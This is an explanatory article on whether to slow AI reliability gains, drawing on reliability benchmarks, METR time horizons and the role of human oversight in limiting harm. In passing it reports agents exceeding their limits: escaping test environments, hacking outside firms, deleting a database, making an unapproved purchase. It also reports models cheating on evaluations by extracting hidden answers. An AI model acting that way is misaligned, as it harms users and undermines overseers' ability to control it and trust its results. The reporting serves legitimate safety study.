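# Whether to slow gains in the reliability of AI systems for the sake of safety, and who would decide

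## What would it mean to slow the reliability of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can increasingly carry out longer tasks with fewer failures. Some researchers, campaigners and company leaders want developers to slow that improvement so that the people who study, test and regulate the systems can keep up. Opponents say a slowdown would cost lives by delaying medical advances, let rival companies or countries take the lead, and leave people with error-prone software for longer. The debate became widely known in 2023. In 2026 it spread to the leading companies, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, published essays in favour of limits.

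Most of that argument concerns capability, meaning what an AI system can do at its best, which developers usually measure by average test scores. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does what it can do, including under changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. In 2025, for example, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, with little human input.) Operator found eggs and bought them for $31.43 without being asked, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard requiring the user to confirm any purchase. Finding a seller and completing the order took considerable capability, but failing to stop where the user expected was a failure of reliability.

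*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four parts, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. A New York City chatbot for businesses lacked it, giving different wrong answers when ten journalists asked the same question. Robustness means that performance holds up when a tool times out, or when a customer writes "please end my plan" instead of "I want to cancel my subscription". Predictability means that the agent's confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, and refers to a limit on the damage when something goes wrong.

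An average score doesn't show most of this. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of its attempts at a task has a 99.8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but a 17 percent chance of succeeding all five times. The first figure measures something close to capability, and the second something close to reliability.

A few more terms recur in the debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Compute is the specialised chips, and the running time on them, that developers use to train and run models. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. It is separate from reliability, since an agent could consistently pursue the wrong aim. The safety margin is the distance between what AI systems can do and what people can currently make safe, check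 or stop. People who want a slowdown mostly want to protect that margin.

### Why small gains matter in long tasks

If an AI agent's task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and any failed step makes the whole task fail, the agent completes the task with probability $p^n$.

| Chance that one step succeeds | Chance of completing 100 steps | Task length at which the odds are even |
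|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 percent | about 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 37 percent | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90 percent | about 693 steps |

The last column comes from solving $p^n = 1/2$, which gives $n = \ln 2 / (-\ln p)$, or roughly $0.69/(1-p)$ when $p$ is close to 1. The length of task that an agent can manage is therefore inversely proportional to its error rate, so a tenfold cut in errors allows tasks ten times as long. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability per step barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but on a job of 100 steps it separates an agent that usually fails from one that usually finishes. A modest slowdown in reliability gains could therefore hold back a large share of the work that people would otherwise hand to agents.

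Both assumptions are too simple, though. Agents can notice and repair mistakes, as people do. The online discussion *Reliability is way more important than people realized* includes the suggestion that people are reliable largely because they catch their errors, helped by jobs structured to make mistakes less fatal. If an agent with a 95 percent success rate per step repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.5 percent, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 0.6 to 61 percent.

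Failures also cluster. An agent that never fails a step in half of its jobs and fails 2 percent of steps in the other half still averages 99 percent success per step, but it completes 57 percent of its 100-step jobs, where the formula $p^n$ gives 37 percent. The formula is therefore useful for showing how errors compound, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if failures fall on an identifiable set of tasks, people can keep those tasks for themselves, which they can't do if the same number of failures could fall anywhere.

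### The calls to slow down

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called that March for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, followed on 28 July 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which said companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation. Later the same day OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence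 (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

The six-month pause proposed in 2023 was narrower than its reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it covered the training of larger models, but not other research or products already on the market, and offers the compute used in a training run as a workable proxy for a model's power. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. They wanted the laboratories to use the six months to agree on shared safety rules, with outside auditing.

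The July 2026 statement asks for less. Its only request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." for pacing automated AI development. The signers say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which could set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. Progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers also say that each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier together.

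*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the workers' request as one for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The workers do not ask anyone to slow down now. Their request sets no date, speed or threshold, and it does not bind their employers.

That modesty probably helps explain why the list is so long and its signers so senior. It had 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy captured in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and later grew to 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some signers attached comments in a personal capacity, and their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort could work only internationally and warned that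 a bad version might make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies want the option of slowing, but much weaker evidence that they agree on when to use it.

The statement's timing was due partly to OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to build defenses against the new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

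### Four things that "slowing" can mean

A company can slow its research. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable.

A company can slow training. Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training environment. The company said this came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

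A third course is to finish a model and delay its release. Anthropic did this with Mythos in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company declined to offer the model to the public on the grounds that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

A company can also release a system but limit its autonomy, meaning how much it may do without a person's approval. OpenAI has moved somewhat in this direction in its own labs. It had planned to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but now talks of a "tandem" between people and machines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

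Slower research and slower training delay the next model and any gain in reliability it would have brought. A delayed release makes the public wait, while the developer can keep using the better model in-house. Limits on autonomy leave $p$, the success rate per step, unchanged and reduce $n$, the number of steps the agent takes in a row. An agent that succeeds on 99 percent of steps completes 100 in a row 37 percent of the time, but it completes ten in a row 90 percent of the time. A person who checks after every tenth step will therefore usually find nothing wrong, and will lose at most ten steps when something is. But such limits themselves depend on the agent's reliability, as when Operator skipped the confirmation it should have requested before buying the eggs.

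Some slowing happens without anyone ordering it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new AI methods from innovation (turning them into products), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use them) and diffusion (their spread through society). It describes diffusion in safety-critical areas as already slow. Limits on research and training affect invention, while a delayed release affects the later stages, which users' caution may already be slowing.

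### Pacing and pausing

Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement without stopping it, whereas a pause is a temporary halt to improving frontier models. Amodei insists on the difference. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman similarly said in September that pacing does not mean an end to innovation.

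Critics think developers should stop rather than slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. The comparison is persuasive only to readers who already believe that the danger is close and that nobody can see it coming, whereas Amodei's case rests on the belief that careful developers can see a fair amount.

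Pausing and pacing can also be stages of one plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations over an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the US lead allowed. Some real decisions also fit both labels. Anthropic has halted the start of one training run while continuing its research, which is pacing by the definition above, though the halt to that run could also be called a pause.

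### Does anyone want to slow reliability itself?

The main public proposals would pace gains in capability or the use of AI to build new AI. The 2023 signers wanted to hold back more powerful models, the July 2026 signers want tools for pacing automated AI development, and Amodei wants slower gains in capability. OpenAI's essay is about how capable AI becomes relative to people, and suggests measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Reliability rises or stalls along with capability, because the same research and training runs produce both.

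Capability and reliability are only loosely linked, however. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, so it may be possible to slow one while working on the other. The people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause also asked developers to refocus on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", and several of those words describe reliability. Their pause would have slowed gains in capability and, if it worked, sped up gains in reliability.

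Proposals to slow gains in reliability itself are hard to find. The closest are arguments that systems that look safer can make people less safe. The blog post *The valley of medium reliability* (2018) gives the example of satellite navigation, which was harmless while drivers distrusted it, became dangerous when it was good enough for them to trust it too much, and then became less dangerous as it improved further. *Would more dangerous AI be safer* uses the example of the Dutch town of Drachten, where planners removed signs, signals and kerbs from a busy intersection and accidents fell, because drivers who were unsure of the rules slowed down and made eye contact. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, asks in its subtitle whether the effort to make AI safe is "a climb to Armageddon".

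None of this is enough by itself to support a policy of holding reliability down, and the valley argument may support the opposite. If the middle of the valley is the dangerous part, slow progress keeps people there longer. The alternatives are to stay on the near side, where systems are too patchy for anyone to rely on, or to cross quickly. *AI demands unprecedented reliability* favours reaching the far side, on the grounds that societies come to depend on useful things and then struggle to stop, as Ireland did with the potato before the blight.

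## How reliable are AI agents now, and how fast is that changing?

Whether to slow agents' development or speed it up depends partly on how well they work now. The two research groups that have done the most to measure this track different things. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measured reliability and found that two years of new models had brought only small gains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task an agent can complete half the time and finds that it keeps doubling every few months. These results are compatible, but they lead to very different guesses about what agents will be fit for in a year or two.

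### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent tried each task five times. The team then reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time.

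They designed their twelve metrics so that an agent can't score well simply by being accurate. For outcome consistency, for example, a task's score is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeed. With five attempts, the score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions, their order, and the time and money it used across attempts. The robustness metrics divide the agent's accuracy under a disturbance by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

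Predictability is scored from the confidence the agent reports after each task. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which outputs to check.

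For safety, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. The score is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves safety out, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 times and does something catastrophic on the hundredth.

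Consistency was the main weakness. Agents often failed tasks they had solved before. They chose similar kinds of action across runs but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most agents were robust to broken tools and altered formats, but several had trouble when someone rephrased the request. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse. The newest models also break far fewer rules than older ones. Incorrect charges and refunds are the most common remaining violation.

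Across the 15 agents on Princeton's live results page, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80 percent, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which of its answers are wrong.

Those scores can fairly be said to show "small improvements", but the improvements look small partly because of how the team built the scores. The worst agent falls 0.31 short of a perfect score and the best falls 0.13 short, less than half as far. The least accurate agent also scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, ahead of ten of the other 14, because it fails the same tasks every time. A customer wouldn't call that agent reliable, though an engineer reasonably might, because its failures are predictable and people know not to use it.

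The team has also corrected two problems in its own work. An early version mistakenly gave a consistency score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all, which made agents look more erratic than they were. The researchers then found that agents could access GAIA's answers, in some cases by browsing to a copy online, and closed the routes they found. The general pattern held after both corrections.

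The tracker does not cover the current generation of models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the GPT-6 models, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The tracker also uses only two benchmarks, with a single software setup for each, so it is better evidence of how uneven reliability is than of how reliable agents are now.

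### Similar models, different habits

For newer models, the clearest evidence of unevenness comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis that asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, which the firm published in October, reports 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

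The rate doesn't reflect how many questions each model answers correctly. If two models each answered 60 percent correctly, the one that guessed at Astra's rate would get about 24 percent of all the questions wrong, and the one that guessed at Argon's rate would get fewer than 2 percent wrong. A gap that wide between leading models suggests that whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know depends heavily on how its developer trains it, and not only on how capable it is. The test covers factual recall, though, and a model that declines such questions may still make mistakes in tasks such as handling a refund.

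### METR's time horizons

METR begins with people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks that a computer can score automatically. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. AI agents then try the same tasks, normally six times each. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, predicting success from the logarithm of human completion time. One way to write the curve is

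$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the task's length for a person, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80 percent.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish these tasks faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the people it times are new to the task, so a two-hour horizon means roughly what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not what someone who knows the project could do.

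METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a 50 percent horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, one of 5 hours 20 minutes. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

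The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

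Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it tenfold again, to five hours, so recent growth is more impressive than it looks as a straight line on the chart.

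Like Operator's unapproved purchase of eggs, cheating is a reliability failure in a capable agent. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

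### From 50 percent to 99 percent

Few people would hand important work to an agent that fails half the time, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more for practical use. The philosopher Toby Ord's half-life model offers a simple way to estimate them. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then decays the way a radioactive substance does:

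$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

This is the $p^n$ formula for tasks with many steps, with continuous time in place of separate steps. To find the horizon for any success rate $q$, set the right-hand side equal to $q$ and solve for $t$:

$$t_q = h \log_2(1/q).$$

For 80 percent the logarithm is 0.32, so the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon. For 99 percent it is 0.0145, or about one seventieth.

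In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Given the 50 percent figure, the half-life model predicts 44 minutes at 80 percent. The two measurements also imply horizons at higher success rates, since two points determine a logistic curve.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon under the half-life model | GPT-5's horizon on a logistic curve through METR's two figures |
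|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80 percent | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90 percent | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99 percent | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |

The bottom rows are extrapolations, and METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Still, the measured drop from the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is steeper than a constant failure rate would produce, and so was the drop for OpenAI's earlier o3, from 1 hour 32 minutes to 20 minutes. Fithian's flat stretch may partly explain this, since both 80 percent horizons fall inside it, where a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty.

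METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent trends have been very similar. If they do, and the horizon doubles every four months, then under the half-life model an agent's failure rate per hour of human work halves in the same time. That is a large gain in reliability, even if little of it shows up in Princeton's scores. Even so, GPT-5's 99 percent horizon would need about eight doublings to reach an eight-hour working day under the half-life model, or ten on the logistic curve. Counting from August 2025, agents would be able to complete a day's work 99 times in 100 sometime in 2028, on tasks as tidy as METR's.

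The half-life model also fits individual tasks poorly. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded six times out of six on about a third and failed every time on another third. If the failure rate were constant, as the model assumes, GPT-5 would have succeeded every time on fewer than 7 percent of those tasks. Much of the failure therefore depends on the particular task and not on chance errors along the way. That would be useful if agents could recognise the tasks they will fail, but the Princeton discrimination scores suggest that they often can't.

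### Work outside the test suite

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update added tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

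Results are similar for office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The widest gap comes from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons and compared them with the companies' data at 80 percent success. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam puts the converted horizon for the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes.

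The true gap is probably smaller. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and it looks too long. If the best models' 50 percent horizon is about a 40-hour week, even the half-life model puts their 80 percent horizon near 13 hours. Some real requests are also impossible for anyone to fulfil, which lowers the success rate at every task length, an objection Naam takes up. But correcting for a factor of two would still leave a very large difference between tidy tasks and ordinary work.

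### Does reliability come with scale?

In the 2025 exchange *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued about what would close that gap. They started from Narayanan's view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. On this view, agents must learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, but people are reluctant to let them practise where mistakes have serious consequences.

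Cotra saw two possible ways around this. Skills learned in games, code and simulations, where failure has no real consequences, might transfer to other tasks. Or a small team might build a slow and very expensive agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding by triple-checking everything. Narayanan said such an agent would be very convincing, since the high costs would not last long, but he had seen no evidence that reliability could be solved "without new innovations, simply by using more compute".

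The GPT-5 figures support Narayanan's view of triple-checking. Suppose that tasks near the model's horizon fall into three equal groups: it always succeeds on one, always fails on another and succeeds half the time on the third. A single attempt then succeeds 50 percent of the time, as does a majority vote over three attempts. A flawless checker that picks out any success among the three attempts raises the rate to 62.5 percent, but more attempts can't raise it above 67 percent because the model always fails on a third of the tasks.

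New models moved tasks out of that last group, which repeated attempts could not do. Here the evidence favours Cotra, whose own forecasts proved too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. Opus 4.6 was halfway to the median within weeks.

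Whether that counts as scale or as innovation depends partly on how the terms are defined. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a score. Developers can apply large amounts of compute to it wherever a machine can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR also found models weakest in these areas.

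Developers can reduce some failures by working on them directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, inspired by a real incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is better evidence that developers can fix a known fault than that they can prevent the next one. Similarly, the Princeton team found that calibration and rule-following improved, which it thinks is probably because developers worked on them, while consistency and discrimination barely changed.

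Narayanan's speed limit has therefore loosened most for tasks where mistakes do little harm and a computer can detect them. In the shopping and wedding planning Cotra had in mind, an agent spends someone's money and nobody can score the result automatically. The argument that scale alone will make agents reliable at such tasks is still weak.

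## Does unreliability limit the harm that AI can do?

Unreliability may protect people, because an AI system acting alone would have to get many steps right to do serious harm. An agent too erratic to plan a wedding on its own is probably also too erratic to break into a company's network, copy what it finds and cover its tracks. A system that often makes mistakes will usually go wrong somewhere along the way, and people will notice some of the failed attempts, stop the system and learn what to guard against. On this argument, unreliability is part of today's safety margin, and every gain in reliability reduces that margin.

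The premise about many steps fits deliberate attacks much better than accidents. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against its instructions, and deleting a database can take a single command. The premise also depends on the AI working without help, but a person who uses AI in an attack can correct its mistakes, as programmers do every day.

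Anthropic has relied on a version of the argument in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview, the model the company held back that spring, would contribute to serious harm by acting on its own. The company considers such harm very unlikely when models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people review their work closely. The risk from Mythos Preview was harder to dismiss because Anthropic thought the model might manage every task in the scenarios under study if it had enough computing time, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. The only weaknesses the company still generally counted on were limits on the model's reliability and on its ability to act covertly. Anthropic also argued that if earlier models had been steadily pursuing harmful aims, they would have slipped up and given some warning. It rated the overall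 risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### Many attempts at a hard task

Suppose a harmful task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, so that one attempt succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time. That looks like good protection until the agent tries again. If nobody notices the failures and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

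$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{500} \approx 0.95.$$

Now suppose people notice one failure in five, and shut the agent down for good when they do. An attempt succeeds with probability $s$. It fails and gets noticed with probability $(1-s)d$, where $d$ is the share of failures that people notice. Otherwise the agent tries again. The chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)d} = \frac{0.006}{0.006 + 0.994 \times 0.2} \approx 0.03.$$

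The agent is as unreliable as before, so the drop from 95 percent to 3 percent comes entirely from people noticing its failures. The same calculation gives a different result for more reliable agents.

| Success rate per step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Eventual success if nobody notices failures (500 attempts) | If people notice 2 percent of failures | If people notice 20 percent | If people notice every failure |
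|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.6 percent | 95 percent | 23 percent | 3 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 37 percent | nearly 100 percent | 97 percent | 74 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | nearly 100 percent | nearly 100 percent | 98 percent | 90 percent |

The least reliable agent's mistakes protect people mainly because people can notice them. That protection almost disappears with the most reliable agent, because nine in ten of its attempts succeed the first time, and spotting every failure would not stop those. People would have to catch the agent during an attempt or build one that doesn't make the attempt.

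Real attempts are not independent, so the 95 percent figure isn't a forecast. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time, and if an agent fails a harmful task every time, 500 attempts achieve no more than one. But an agent that can learn from its failures will improve over repeated attempts.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run a test that resembles the column in which nobody notices. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. AISI found that a later version of the same model completed it in six of ten. If the steps were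 independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would be enough to produce that improvement.

Even the earlier version would have had about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. So by the spring of 2026, unreliability alone was already weak protection for a badly defended network. Newer models fail less often. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on a test of complete attacks, including planning and recovery from mistakes, rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

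People do learn from failures they notice. For example, OpenAI's July disclosure about its escaped agents helped prompt the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. It is less clear whether small failures teach the right lessons. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a physicist turned AI safety researcher compares the problem to worrying that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, and then one with a fifth, doesn't settle the question. Similarly, nobody could safely test what AI systems will do the first time they get a real opportunity to take power irreversibly, and there would be "no do-overs".

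That objection implies that early failures may not prepare people for later ones, but also that a good record in tests may not hold under other conditions. The same researcher gives the example of a car that works 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and then fails in cold rain.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen and colleagues turn the idea that failures protect people into a general argument against AI safety measures. They present it as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but few people will accept the conclusion. In their example, you are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. The kind thing to do is refuse, because she may break a few bones if she falls from four feet but may die if she falls from higher up.

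Their version for AI has four premises. The first is that a serious failure will happen, meaning an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails in this way, the worse people should expect the result to be. The third is that safety measures delay the first failure while AI continues to improve, which raises the expected power of AI when it fails. The fourth is that people shouldn't do things they expect to make matters worse. The conclusion is that people shouldn't provide the safety measures.

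The philosophers do not object to sterile surgical instruments or aircraft maintenance checklists. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't obviously make scalpels more dangerous over time, so the premises about power don't apply.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, since safety might improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers offer three replies. First, every safeguard depends on fallible people, rules or devices, a problem they call bottlenecking. Second, they describe a perfection barrier, meaning that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, but doing damage takes no such precision. Third, AI could help with safety, but its power to protect and its power to harm would then fluctuate relative to each other, and safety might fail the first time the power to harm was greater.

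Whether failure is certain depends on how its yearly chance changes. A chance that stays at 1 percent a year adds up to 63 percent over a century and approaches certainty after that. A chance that starts at 10 percent and halves every year adds up to only about 19 percent, however long people wait. Bottlenecking matters because it suggests that the yearly chance can't keep falling. The philosophers give reasons to expect it to stop falling at some level, but they don't show what that level is, and if it is low enough, people could be safe for a very long time.

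Mitigation means accepting that AI systems will fail and limiting the damage. The philosophers reply that the same human bottlenecks limit mitigation, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. Measures that soften failures may also change when they happen, and later failures would involve more powerful AI. A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability* offers a counterexample from nuclear power. Some reactors have a specially shaped concrete floor that separates molten fuel into masses too small to sustain a chain reaction, without anyone having to act. However, engineers understand molten fuel better than anyone understands future AI systems.

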